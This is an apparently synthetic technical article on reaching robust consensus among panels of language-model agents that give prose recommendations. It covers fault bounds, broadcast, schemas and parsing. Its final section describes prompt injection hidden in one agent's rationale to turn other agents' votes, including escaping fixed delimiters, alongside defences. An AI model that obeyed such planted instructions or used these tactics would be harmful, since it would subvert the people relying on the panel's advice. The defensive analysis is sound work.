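# Robust consensus among language model agents that give free-text recommendations

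## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Robust consensus among language model agents is the problem of getting one dependable recommendation from several language models that answer the same question in prose, when some answers may be wrong and some may be deliberately misleading. An agent here is a language model with its instructions and any tools, acting as one member of a panel. Each agent submits a proposal made up of a verdict (the option it recommends), a rationale (its reasons, in free text) and any evidence it cites. Much of the theory comes from distributed computing, where engineers have worked since the late 1970s on keeping a group of computers in agreement while some malfunction. That theory assumes that two values are either identical or different, but two prose answers can partly agree.

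Developers build panels of models because one answer from one model gives little indication of how far to trust it. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a large body of work in which models debate, deliberate or sit as committees to improve performance and reliability, and a voting or pooling step then merges the results. The merged result may be a verdict on a scientific claim, a triage recommendation or a plan. A panel is also attractive for security, because an attacker who captures one agent out of ten ought to have less influence than one who captures the only agent.

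The crudest way to merge ten answers is to count identical ones and choose the most common. This works tolerably well for numbers but fails for advice such as "Roll back: errors rose from 0.2% to 1.4%" and "Revert to the previous version; failures are seven times higher". Both sentences recommend the same action on the same evidence (1.4 is seven times 0.2), but a program that compares strings counts them as different answers. If every honest agent words its advice differently, each honest answer is counted only once, and two colluding agents win by submitting the same sentence.

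### The rollback case

Ten agents advise an engineering team on whether to roll back a software release, or reinstall the previous version. Each agent picks one of three verdicts: roll back, keep, or need more data. The team assumes that at most two agents are Byzantine, meaning they may behave arbitrarily, including lying and colluding. In the usual notation, n = 10 is the number of agents and f = 2 is the largest number assumed to be Byzantine.

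| Agents | Kind | Verdict | What they submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | honest | roll back | "Roll back: errors rose from 0.2% to 1.4%"; "Revert to the previous version; failures are seven times higher"; three more in other words |
| 6 to 8 | honest | keep | "Keep it; the spike came from one region"; two more in other words |
| 9 | Byzantine | roll back | "Roll back: errors rose from 0.2% to 14%" |
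| 10 | Byzantine | keep | a plausible reason for keeping the release, with an instruction to the reader hidden in it |

The verdicts are 6 to 4 for rolling back. Among the honest agents alone they are 5 to 3, so roll back is also the honest plurality, the verdict that more honest agents hold than any other. In a real deployment, nobody could make the second count because nobody knows which agents are honest.

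The two Byzantine agents' votes cancel out, so the harm in this case comes from the text of their proposals. Agent 9 supports the winning verdict with a figure ten times too high, and if that figure reaches the final summary, the summary will make a bad release look like an emergency. Agent 10 votes for the losing verdict, but its proposal still goes to every reader model (any model that takes another agent's proposal as input).

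An honest agent follows the procedure and submits what it actually concluded, even if that conclusion is wrong. Agents 1 to 5 and agents 6 to 8 looked at the same release and cannot all have given the best advice.

### Byzantine faults, and what a protocol can promise

The term "Byzantine" goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared faulty computers to traitors in an army. Several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan, communicating only by messenger, although some of them are traitors. All loyal generals must decide on the same plan (condition A), and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one (condition B). The researchers called condition B "hard to formalize" because it requires saying precisely what a bad plan is, which they did not try to do. The same difficulty arises with panels of language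 models.

Byzantine faults, in which a component behaves arbitrarily, can be accidental. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* lists software bugs and operator mistakes as causes alongside malicious attacks. Their 2002 algorithm keeps several copies of a service in step and requires those copies to be deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of operations must produce the same results. A copy that returns a different result is therefore faulty. This test does not work for language model agents, because agents can differ without being faulty. Agents 6 to 8 differ from agents 1 to 5 and none of the eight is faulty, so dissent alone does not identify an attacker.

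Textbooks now usually state three requirements for a consensus protocol:

- **Agreement:** no two honest participants decide differently.
- **Validity:** the decision stands in a proper relation to what the honest participants put in. In a common version, if they all start with the same value, they must decide on that value.
- **Termination:** every honest participant eventually decides.

That version of validity constrains the outcome only when the honest participants are unanimous. In the rollback case they split 5 to 3, so a protocol could output "keep", or even "need more data", and still satisfy it. A team that wants the honest plurality to win needs a stronger property than this textbook one.

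Termination gets less attention than the other requirements of consensus, but it seems to be the one that groups of language models most often fail to meet. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents built on the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B try to settle on a number between 0 and 50 by exchanging proposals and justifications for up to 50 rounds. Consensus was valid if all honest agents ended on the same number and at least one of them had started with it. A game that stopped early without meeting both conditions counted as invalid, and one that ran out of rounds counted as no consensus. When they added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs per setting, invalid outcomes stayed rare and most failures were timeouts. They tested one attack strategy on one family of models, so the pattern may not generalize far,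 but an attacker can succeed by preventing any decision.

### Why two faults require at least seven agents

The best-known result in the field is that agreement among n participants, of whom up to f are Byzantine, requires n ≥ 3f + 1. For f = 2, this means at least seven participants. The panel of ten would meet the bound even with f = 3.

*On the Impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n Equals 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, gives the proof by partition. For example, a panel of six agents, two of them possibly Byzantine, is one agent too small. The proof divides the panel into three pairs, A, B and C, and compares three situations.

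1. Pairs A and B start with "roll back", and pair C has crashed. Up to two agents may always be silent, so A and B cannot wait for C indefinitely. They decide to roll back.
2. Pairs B and C start with "keep", and pair A has crashed. By the same reasoning B and C decide to keep.
3. Nobody has crashed. A starts with "roll back", C starts with "keep", and B is Byzantine. B sends "roll back" to A and "keep" to C, while the network delays every message between A and C.

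A cannot tell the third situation from the first, so A decides to roll back. C cannot tell the third situation from the second, so C decides to keep. Two honest pairs have reached opposite decisions, and no cleverer protocol could have prevented this, because nothing they received distinguished the situations.

Castro and Liskov reach the same bound by counting. A participant can wait for at most n − f replies, since f agents may never reply. Any two sets of n − f replies have at least n − 2f senders in common. Up to f of those may be Byzantine, so at least n − 3f honest agents are in both sets. The sets must share at least one honest agent, so n must exceed 3f. With f = 2, the guaranteed number of shared honest agents is zero for six agents, one for seven, and four for ten.

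The bound depends on the attacker being able to do two things at once: send different messages to different recipients, and delay honest messages for longer than the recipients will wait. Decentralized Thoughts points out that if agents can only crash, or if every message arrives within a known time, a group can survive the loss of any minority. (The generals of Lamport and colleagues do have timely messages and still need more than two-thirds loyalty, but only because a traitor can misreport what someone else told him. With unforgeable signatures the generals can cope with any number of traitors.)

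Many real panels use a simpler setup, in which one program collects all ten proposals and computes one result. No second decision can conflict with it, so the partition argument does not apply. The number f still matters, because two Byzantine votes count as much as two honest ones. The team also has to trust the collecting program completely. Xu and colleagues observe that work on combining language model outputs normally assumes either that such a trusted coordinator exists or that nobody misbehaves.

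Even when n is large enough, the bound shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that language models will carry one out when a prompt tells them to cooperate. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted agents can fail to agree even well inside the safe region, which is a good reason to put the counting and the thresholds in ordinary code. Replication also brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, as Castro and Liskov warn, because the chance of more than f faults is then not much smaller than the chance of a single fault. Ten agents that run on the same model are an obvious example, since a misleading graph or planted sentence that fools one of them will probably fool several.

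### Reliable broadcast and the quorum

When agents exchange proposals directly, the first defence is to ensure everyone receives the same ones. Otherwise, agent 9 could recommend "roll back" to half the panel and "keep" to the other half. Reliable broadcast, which Bracha published in the 1980s, prevents this. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) lists its three guarantees. If the sender is honest, every honest agent eventually accepts the version it sent. No two honest agents accept different versions. If one honest agent accepts a version, all of them eventually do.

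For the panel of ten the procedure runs as follows:

1. The sender sends its proposal to all ten agents.
2. Each agent repeats ("echoes") to everyone the first version it receives from that sender, and never echoes another.
3. An agent that receives the same version in echoes from eight agents (n − f) sends everyone a vote for it. An agent that receives three votes (f + 1) for a version also votes for it, since at least one of the three must be honest.
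4. An agent that receives eight votes for a version accepts it.

Only one version can collect eight echoes. Any two groups of eight agents out of ten share at least six members, at most two of whom are Byzantine, so at least four honest agents would have to echo both versions, which the rules forbid. The last guarantee holds because any eight votes include at least six from honest agents. Those votes reach everybody, and they exceed the three needed to make the remaining agents vote. The method needs channels on which recipients know who sent each message, but no other cryptography. Its drawback is heavy traffic, because the number of messages grows with the square of n and each carries the full text.

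Reliable broadcast does not check the content of messages, so it delivers both agent 9's false 14% and agent 10's hidden instruction to every agent intact.

A quorum is the number of agents that must back an outcome before it counts. It is usually set at 2f + 1, which is five for this panel. At most two of any five agents are Byzantine, so at least three (f + 1) are honest. Byzantine agents therefore cannot form a quorum alone, and honest agents are a majority of any quorum. In the rollback case, the six proposals for rolling back reach the quorum, but the four for keeping do not.

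In the classical setting, a quorum of five also prevents two conflicting outcomes from both winning. Any two groups of five in a panel of exactly 3f + 1 = 7 share at least three members, at least one of whom must be honest, and an honest agent backs only one outcome. This guarantee is lost in a panel of ten, where two groups of five need not share anyone. Xu and colleagues, who test their protocol with the same sizes (n = 10, f = 2, quorum 5), prevent conflicting outcomes differently. Reliable broadcast gives every honest agent the same proposals, and each honest agent runs the same deterministic program on them and signs only one result. Ruling out two winners through overlap alone would require a quorum of seven.

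### Agreement, fidelity to the honest agents, and truth

A panel's designers may want any of three things: that the agents, or the copies of the program that read their recommendations, reach the same output; that this output match the honest agents' views; and that it be true. Small changes to the rollback case show that a panel can achieve some of these without the others, although people tend to speak of "consensus" as though it delivered all three.

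Suppose that two engineers each run a copy of the counting program, that ties go to "keep", and that the panel doesn't use reliable broadcast. Both Byzantine agents send "roll back" to the first copy and "keep" to the second. The first copy counts 7 to 3 and outputs "roll back", while the second counts 5 to 5 and outputs "keep", so agreement fails. Suppose also that a network outage in one region caused the errors and the release itself is sound. The first engineer's output then matches the honest plurality but is wrong, while the second engineer's is right but contradicts the honest plurality.

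With reliable broadcast restored, both Byzantine agents might vote "keep" everywhere when the release really is to blame. Both copies would then count 5 to 5 and output "keep". They would agree, but the honest agents voted 5 to 3 against keeping the release, and users would be left with the faulty version.

Xu and colleagues found almost exactly this in their evaluation. In one of 50 tasks, which concerned a climate claim, the honest agents split 5 to 3 for "insufficient" evidence. Both Byzantine agents voted "support", which made a tie, and the protocol's published tie-break rule favoured "support". That verdict received a valid certificate from five distinct signers, whose proposals also passed the protocol's test for similar meaning. Yet it contradicted both the honest plurality and the benchmark's reference label. Requiring the leading verdict to be ahead by at least one vote blocks this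 particular attack. The researchers conclude that their guarantees about a result's form, the number of its signers and the closeness of its meaning do not guarantee its content.

Lamport and colleagues were not worried about such cases, because a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither plan could be called bad. This is reasonable if the generals' opinions are the only basis for judging the plans, but it is much less reassuring when a fact outside the panel, such as whether the new code causes the errors, makes one verdict right and the other harmful.

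A protocol can secure only one of the two kinds of correctness, fidelity to the honest agents. Xu and colleagues score it separately from agreement with the benchmark label, because the label sometimes goes beyond the evidence available to the agents. If most honest agents misread the error graph, even a flawless protocol will report their misreading. The distinction also applies to reasons. The recommendation "Roll back, because errors rose to 14%" matches the honest plurality's verdict, but its claim about errors is false.

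### How text differs from the values in classical protocols

Classical protocols test equality by comparing bytes, but with prose, a person or program has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. In the sample proposals, "errors rose from 0.2% to 1.4%" and "errors rose from 0.2% to 14%" differ only by a decimal point but describe very different releases. The honest proposal in which failures are "seven times higher" reports the same fact as the first of these, yet shares almost no words with it. Reducing each proposal to its verdict makes exact comparison possible again but discards the reasons. As Xu and colleagues put it, two rounds that reach the same label through incompatible reasoning leave identical records.

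Settling for approximate agreement does not relax the bound on n. Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal. Any similarity measure a team adopts also becomes another component that can err or that an attacker can study.

The other difference is that a message can change the agent that reads it. In a classical protocol, a false vote can affect the result of a fixed program but cannot change the program itself. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and may treat part of the data as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. If agent 10's hidden sentence causes one honest agent to switch sides, the panel has three agents working for the attacker, and every threshold that assumed f = 2 is wrong. If the sentence sways the model that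 writes the final recommendation, the number of agents working for the attacker no longer matters.

Text can hinder consensus even when no one intends harm. Before introducing attackers, Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games with only honest agents, across two models and three group sizes. In some games, the prompt warned that Byzantine agents might be present. With Qwen3-14B, the groups reached valid consensus in 75.4% of games without the warning and 59.1% with it, and the groups without the warning converged in half the time.

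## Setting the output format and reading the proposals

A program can count how many agents chose the same label, but it can't reliably tell when differently worded sentences recommend the same thing. The team therefore first has to define an output schema, the set of fields and limits that every proposal must follow. The schema determines how much of a proposal ordinary code can compare and how much a person or a model must interpret.

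### Four formats, from loose to tight

If agents write only prose, they can state reservations, conditions and details that nobody anticipated, but someone has to work out what each agent recommends before counting the recommendations. If each agent also picks a verdict from a fixed list, the count is exact. But the reasons are still free text, so agent 9's false 14% figure gets through as easily as before, and the verdict may contradict the reasons given for it.

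Fixed fields also separate the parts of an agent's reasoning. The agent fills in its confidence, the identifiers of the evidence it used, the key quantity, the direction of change and the scope (which regions, over what period). Code can then compare proposals field by field. But any information without a field is lost. For example, agents 6 to 8 attribute the spike to one region, and they could not report this without a scope field.

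The most restrictive format limits each answer to a few words. Honest agents then tend to write the same string, but only narrow questions can be answered this way. An agent can answer "What was the error rate after the release?" in a few words, but hardly "Should we roll back, and why?"

Every format that uses labels needs an option for agents that cannot tell which label applies. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes a schema that required true or false for each flag, so answering "false" to one of them made a positive claim about the cause of a verdict. If the rollback team left out "need more data", an undecided agent would have to cast a vote it did not mean.

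### What a tighter schema did to honest and hostile proposals

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the schema directly while evaluating their protocol, Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment (H-CSC). They used eight tasks from Climate-FEVER, a benchmark in which a model judges climate statements against evidence. Eight honest agents and two attackers, all using GPT-4o-mini, answered each task under three schemas. The attackers used verdict-preserving attacks, in which they backed the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning for it.

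The researchers turned each proposal into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts on similar subjects. They then measured each embedding's distance from the centre of the honest proposals. The table gives these distances in radians. It also gives the share of attacks caught by each of two detectors, one based on the embeddings and the other on shared words. Both were set to wrongly flag 5% of honest proposals.

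| Schema | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median | Caught by embedding | Caught by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and up to 120 words of prose | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 38% | 81% |
| Verdict and fixed slots, no prose | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 | 50% | 75% |
| Answer of up to six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 | 50% | 50% |

When agents gave short answers instead of free text, the typical honest proposal moved about twenty times closer to the centre, while the typical attack stayed where it was. Under free text, that attack lay just inside the distance that contains 90% of honest proposals, but under short answers it lay well outside. Xu and colleagues conclude that the output schema determines whether agreement on meaning is feasible, which they consider their most transferable finding.

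The figures support a weaker claim. Nearly all of the collapse came from the short answers. Fixed slots, which a team would more plausibly adopt, lowered the honest median by about a quarter and the 90th percentile by only 8%. Detection did not clearly improve either. Of the 16 attacks on each schema, the embedding detector caught eight, up from six, and the shared-words detector caught eight, down from thirteen.

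Xu and colleagues add several caveats. The attackers had only a crude instruction to corrupt the reasoning. The honest agents were a new set, less scattered than those in the main evaluation, where the 90th percentile was 0.992. The short answers were so nearly identical that comparing strings would have worked without any embedding. The short-answer agents also answered a different question, generated from the evidence, so the format was not the only change.

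### The rollback proposals in fixed slots

Fixed slots are still useful, mainly because code can check them. A reasonable schema for the rollback panel has seven restricted or short fields and one rationale of at most 60 words. Three of the proposals appear below, with illustrative entries where the original sentences gave no detail. E1 is the error log, and E2 is its breakdown by region.

| Field | Agent 2 (honest) | Agent 6 (honest) | Agent 9 (Byzantine) |
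|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | roll back | keep | roll back |
| Condition | none | none | none |
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Evidence | E1 | E1, E2 | E1 |
| Error rate, before and after | 0.2%, 1.4% | 0.2%, 1.4% | 0.2%, 14% |
| Direction | up | up | up |
| Scope | all regions | one region | all regions |
| Rationale | "Revert to the previous version; failures are seven times higher" | "Keep it; the spike came from one region" | "Roll back: errors rose from 0.2% to 14%" |

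Agent 2 had mentioned only a ratio, and the slot now requires the two numbers behind that ratio. Agents 2 and 6 turn out to agree about the error rate but differ about scope, which the engineers can settle. Agent 9's figure is now in its own field, so a program can look up E1 and find 1.4%.

That lookup has to compare values. Checking that the cited identifiers exist, or that agents cite the same ones, does little to expose attackers, because the more careful ones in the H-CSC evaluation cited only real evidence, and the overlap of identifiers barely separated them from honest agents. The confidence field deserves little trust, since a Byzantine agent can write any number there. The format keeps the rationale because some good reasons fit no slot, although agent 10 can also put its hidden instruction there.

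### Whether format limits harm reasoning

A schema should not make honest agents worse at the task. This concern goes back to Tam and colleagues, who in 2024 compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML, which are standard notations for labelled fields. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises their results as mixed, since reasoning often declined but some models did best with JSON.

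Later work separates two possible causes. One is the prompt, which requires the model to reason and format its answer at the same time. The other is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the format was requested only in the prompt.

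*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found a very different result for the same Haiku model. On 100 hard competition problems, its accuracy fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% either way. The two results are probably compatible, because Lee and colleagues used fairly simple schemas, while Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to state its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach and a verification of each step. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of tokens, but the token limit does not explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the allowance. Stronger models can also lose some accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

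The H-CSC schema experiment, which also used GPT-4o-mini, measured how far apart proposals were and how many attacks each detector caught. Its results don't show whether the tighter schemas made the agents' verdicts less accurate.

Constrained decoding itself looks fairly harmless, and there is a short argument for why. Let P be the probability that a model gives the correct answer after a fixed piece of reasoning. At each step t along that answer, let Z_t be the total probability of the tokens that the format permits. Blocking the other tokens and rescaling changes the probability of the correct answer to

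P / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the result cannot be lower than P, as long as the format allows the correct answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Constrained Decoding*. They also report that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding on open models of up to 32 billion parameters when both used the same prompt and expected format. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from restricting answers to valid values, such as exactly four letters when the task called for four.

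Suppose an agent on the rollback panel would write "roll back" with probability 0.60, "keep" with 0.20, "need more data" with 0.10 and something off the list with 0.10. Blocking the off-list answers raises the probability of "roll back" to 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. But if the right answer is "need more data" and the team left it off the list, its probability falls to zero. The proof also holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a prompt that makes the reasoning worse.

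Extra fields can also shift a verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. Models misjudged more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program, even though the verdict came first in the answer. A team should therefore ask only for fields it will use. It is unclear how much these findings apply to advice, since the benchmarks are mostly mathematics, puzzles and code.

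### Writing freely first, then filling the slots

An agent can write directly into the schema, or it can reason in prose and convert the result afterwards. Converting afterwards recovers most of the accuracy lost by writing directly into the schema. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format. Reformatting a free answer in a second call did significantly better than asking for the format directly in 42 combinations and worse in two. Letting the model think at length before its visible answer helped in 43 but hurt in eleven. Fan had models reason first and format later within one response. This raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% when no format was required.

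Forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which is common in deployed software, was the worst arrangement in Fan's tests. It cut the model's accuracy from 60% to 10%. The model usually wrote only the call's arguments and no reasoning.

A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. An alternative uses only one call. The model writes freely until it emits a particular token, and then constrained decoding applies to the final fields. Nguyen and colleagues measured the overhead at fewer than 15 tokens. This method seems the best default for a panel whose agents run on software that supports it.

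It is safer for each agent to fill its own slots, because a mistake then affects only one vote. A central extractor model that converts all ten texts can make the same mistake ten times, and it also becomes a reader model exposed to whatever agent 10 has written. Central extraction is sometimes unavoidable, for instance when the agents belong to different suppliers and deliver only prose.

### From raw text to a countable proposal

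Parsing should run in ordinary code wherever it can, in a fixed order.

1. Validate. Check that every required field is present, that the verdict is on the list, that numbers are numbers and that the rationale is within its limit.
2. Extract. With slots, this means reading the fields. With prose, it means a search pattern or an extractor model. Patterns are fragile: *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one set of patterns failed on 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's answers to one science test and 25.2% of its answers to another.
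3. Normalise. Convert quantities to one unit, so that 0.014, 1.4% and 14 per thousand become the same number. Resolve negation, because "no reason to roll back" contains the words "roll back". Move conditions into their own field.
4. Serialise canonically. Write the fields in a fixed order, with fixed spelling, number format and sorting, so that the same proposal always produces the same bytes. In H-CSC, agents never have to agree on the sentences they wrote, only on a deterministic function of the extracted fields. Keep the original text alongside for anyone who needs to check.
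5. Retry or reject. Return a faulty proposal once, naming the faulty field, and reject it if the second version also fails. Nobody should see the other proposals until the retries are over, or a Byzantine agent could submit nonsense first and write its real answer after reading everyone else's.

Normalising numbers can introduce errors because decimal marks differ between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely used extraction function that assumes a decimal point, although German and French use a comma. A parser that deleted commas would turn an honest agent's "1,4%" into 14%, the same false figure that agent 9 submits.

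Conditional advice needs a rule that the team sets in advance. For example, an agent might recommend "Roll back unless errors fall below 0.5% within the hour". If the condition field records the exception, the program can wait an hour and check the error rate. If the decision is due sooner, the program can count the proposal as "need more data". Counting it as a plain "roll back" would misrepresent the agent's recommendation.

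Rejecting a proposal should not reduce the quorum the others must meet. H-CSC proceeds once it has n − f proposals, eight here, but the quorum stays at five however many arrive.

### Four ways a parser can miscount

A verdict can contradict its own rationale. In an example from the *Deictic Ambiguity* study, GPT-5-mini rejected a claim in its rationale but then gave the verdict that the claim was correct. The study's review of rationales covered only wrong verdicts, so it did not include this case, where the verdict was right.

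*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) reports a far higher rate. The action contradicted the written rationale in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose rationales were visible to others. This was partly because the experimenters' software drew the action at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the action the rationale supported. Attackers can also exploit such mismatches. In the H-CSC evaluation, one proposal kept the verdict "refute" while its rationale said that the evidence supported the claim, and the protocol included it in the group of proposals it certified.

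A second model can detect such cases by reading the rationale with the verdict hidden and inferring which verdict it supports. If the inferred verdict differs from the stated one, the agent gets one chance to correct itself. If they still differ, the proposal counts as missing. Asking for a new rationale to fit the verdict is a poor repair because it produces a justification after the fact.

A text may also contain two verdicts, often because the agent changed its mind midway. A pattern that takes the first match will then return a different verdict from one that takes the last. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) attributes 47% of its parsing failures to several contradictory answers in one response. The failure rate was 1.3% in a hand-checked sample of 500, or six or seven responses, so the 47% is a rough figure. The safe course is to collect every verdict and send the proposal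 back if it contains more than one.

A parser that silently fills in a default does more damage, because its output looks normal. *ABCD* (2026) describes a standard evaluation script that accepts any stray option letter in the text when its main patterns fail. The study's own procedure falls back on the last sentence, and on a random answer if the model gave none. Suppose the rollback parser records "keep" whenever it cannot read a proposal, and two proposals for rolling back are malformed. A count of 6 to 4 for rolling back becomes 6 to 4 for keeping, which meets the quorum of five. If the parser had recorded the two as missing, the count would have been 4 to 4 and neither verdict would have won. The extraction method in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) properly returns a missing value when a model chose no option, and the evaluation scores that as a correct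 extraction. Logging the share of missing values for each agent and model makes a broken parser easy to spot.

Finally, an extractor model can misread or be misled. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a model audited 100 extractions and flagged five, of which a human confirmed one as a clear error, where the answer had changed partway through. A second model can help on harder material. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a grader given both the document and the first model's output matched the reference values 80.5% of the time, against 73.3% for the first model alone. Neither evaluation involved hostile text. For a panel, the extractor should quote the exact words behind each field so that code can check that they appear in the proposal, and a person should check a random sample.

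### When agents use one word for different things

Perfect parsing doesn't help if two agents interpret the same field differently. One may take "error rate" to mean failed requests, and another may take it to mean failed user sessions. The easiest remedy is to define each field in the schema, with a unit and a time window, but this doesn't show whether the agents apply the definitions in the same way.

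Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing this by behaviour. Two agents look at the same series of events, such as records of past releases, and say for each whether a term applies, does not apply, or neither. A public ledger stores their answers. Let k be the number of events on which both took a side, c the number on which they took opposite sides, and p = c/k. Because a small sample can look good by luck, the protocol computes an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction, the Wilson bound:

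u = (p + z²/2k + z·√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

At 95% confidence, z is about 1.645. The protocol certifies the term if u is below a chosen threshold and both agents took a side on a large enough share of the events where at least one did. With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 comparisons with no contradictions, or 87 with one. Agents then use only certified terms for important decisions.

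In simulations with six terms and moderately different agents, this cut disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1%. With agents whose usage differed at random, disagreement fell from 40.7% to 1.8%, but in 95 of 100 such runs the protocol certified no terms at all. That is the correct result for such agents, but it leaves them no certified terms to use. The one test on language models used two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, trained to moderate content differently. Of the six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and "harmful" and "escalate" were among those that failed. Disagreement dropped from 5.3% to 2.6%. Two terms and 50 test events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is two or three contradictions at most.

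The meanings of terms also change when someone updates a model. The protocol therefore repeats the test on new events and withdraws terms that no longer pass. To restore a term, the agent with more definite answers on record sets its meaning, and the other agent adopts it.

The scheme assumes that agents answer honestly during the test. Schoenegger and colleagues think that faking agreement and switching later is probably beyond current systems, but a panel designed to handle Byzantine agents can hardly rely on that. The rule for restoring terms is especially weak because an attacker that always gives a definite answer would get to define the word. Certification also works on pairs of agents, and a panel of ten has 45 pairs. Certification is best suited to finding honest misunderstandings before deployment, with the team choosing the definition when a term fails.

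## Protecting readers from instructions hidden in proposals

Even with a tight schema, each proposal still includes a free-text rationale, where agent 10 hides its instruction. Prompt injection usually reaches a model through a web page, an email or a retrieved document, but in a panel it comes from another member's proposal, which the reader model has to consider to do its job.

The reader of a proposal may be a peer, an evaluator or an aggregator. A hidden instruction may change the vote of a peer that reads the other proposals before voting. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how one compromised agent can exploit the trust between peers to spread malicious intent and compromise a whole network. An evaluator (a model that scores proposals) may score the attacker's proposal too high or the others too low. An aggregator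 may write the recommendation the attacker wants.

Evaluators can fail on very easy material. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, put sums such as 1 + 2 into PDF files and added an instruction to give a particular answer. GPT-4o correctly judged "1 + 2 = 3" to be true in the clean file but answered "false" when the file contained an instruction to do so. This happened even when the instruction was in white text that a human marker would not see. The test used only four problem files and six models from 2024 and 2025, so it shows that such failures happen but gives little evidence of how often. It also suggests that anyone auditing proposals should read the same raw text that the models receive, without its formatting.

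### One text can turn many readers

A Byzantine agent's false vote counts once, but its hidden instruction can change the vote of every agent that reads it. Suppose the rollback panel lets all agents read all ten proposals before a final vote, and agent 10 hides an instruction to vote "keep" in its proposal. Agents 6 to 8 already favour keeping the release, so the attack matters only if it works on agents 1 to 5.

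| Honest agents turned | Roll back | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

If two agents obey the hidden instructions, "keep" wins and meets the quorum of five. The panel then has four unreliable agents instead of two, so the n ≥ 3f + 1 bound would require 13 members. Adding honest agents wouldn't fix this, because they would read the same proposal, and f only limits how many agents write hostile text, not how many obey it.

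How likely is this? If each of the five agents obeys independently with probability p, the chance that at least two obey is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

This is about 2% for p = 5%, which looks tolerable, but about 49% for p = 31%. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 31% as the lowest attack success (the share of attempts in which a model carries out the planted task) among ten models without an added defence. Those models were answering questions about a passage, so the 49% is only an illustration.

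If all five agents run on one model and always react alike, the chance of losing the vote is p, which is 5% or 31%. Independent agents are therefore safer only when p is below about 13%. Above that, an attacker is more likely to get at least two of five independent agents to obey than to get the single shared model to obey.

Real panels presumably fall between these extremes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SecInfer*, found that when one model reads a text repeatedly, its errors tend to occur together, because the hidden instruction shifts the model's probabilities in one direction. When they took the majority of several responses sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks still succeeded 34% to 45% of the time across six tasks, compared with 54% to 87% for a single undefended response.

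### Marking proposals as data

The defence that takes the least compute is to enclose each proposal in markers and tell the reader model to ignore any instructions between them. A variant repeats the real task after the untrusted text. Both add only a few tokens, and neither gives much protection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools and attackers plant text in the tools' output. One attack, worded as an important notice, succeeded 42.2% of the time without a defence, 32.1% with markers and 21.8% with the task repeated. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, markers lowered the success rate of a different attack, which fakes the end of the original exchange, only from 95% to 93%.

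Fixed markers have an obvious weakness. An attacker who knows them can write a closing marker into the proposal, so that the rest seems to stand outside the untrusted text. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, respond with polymorphic prompts, in which a program picks the markers at random for each request. Suppose that the list holds m pairs of markers and the attacker knows the whole list but has to guess which pair is in use. Let r be the average probability that an attack works despite a wrong guess. The chance of a breach is then

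P = 1/m + ((m − 1)/m) × r

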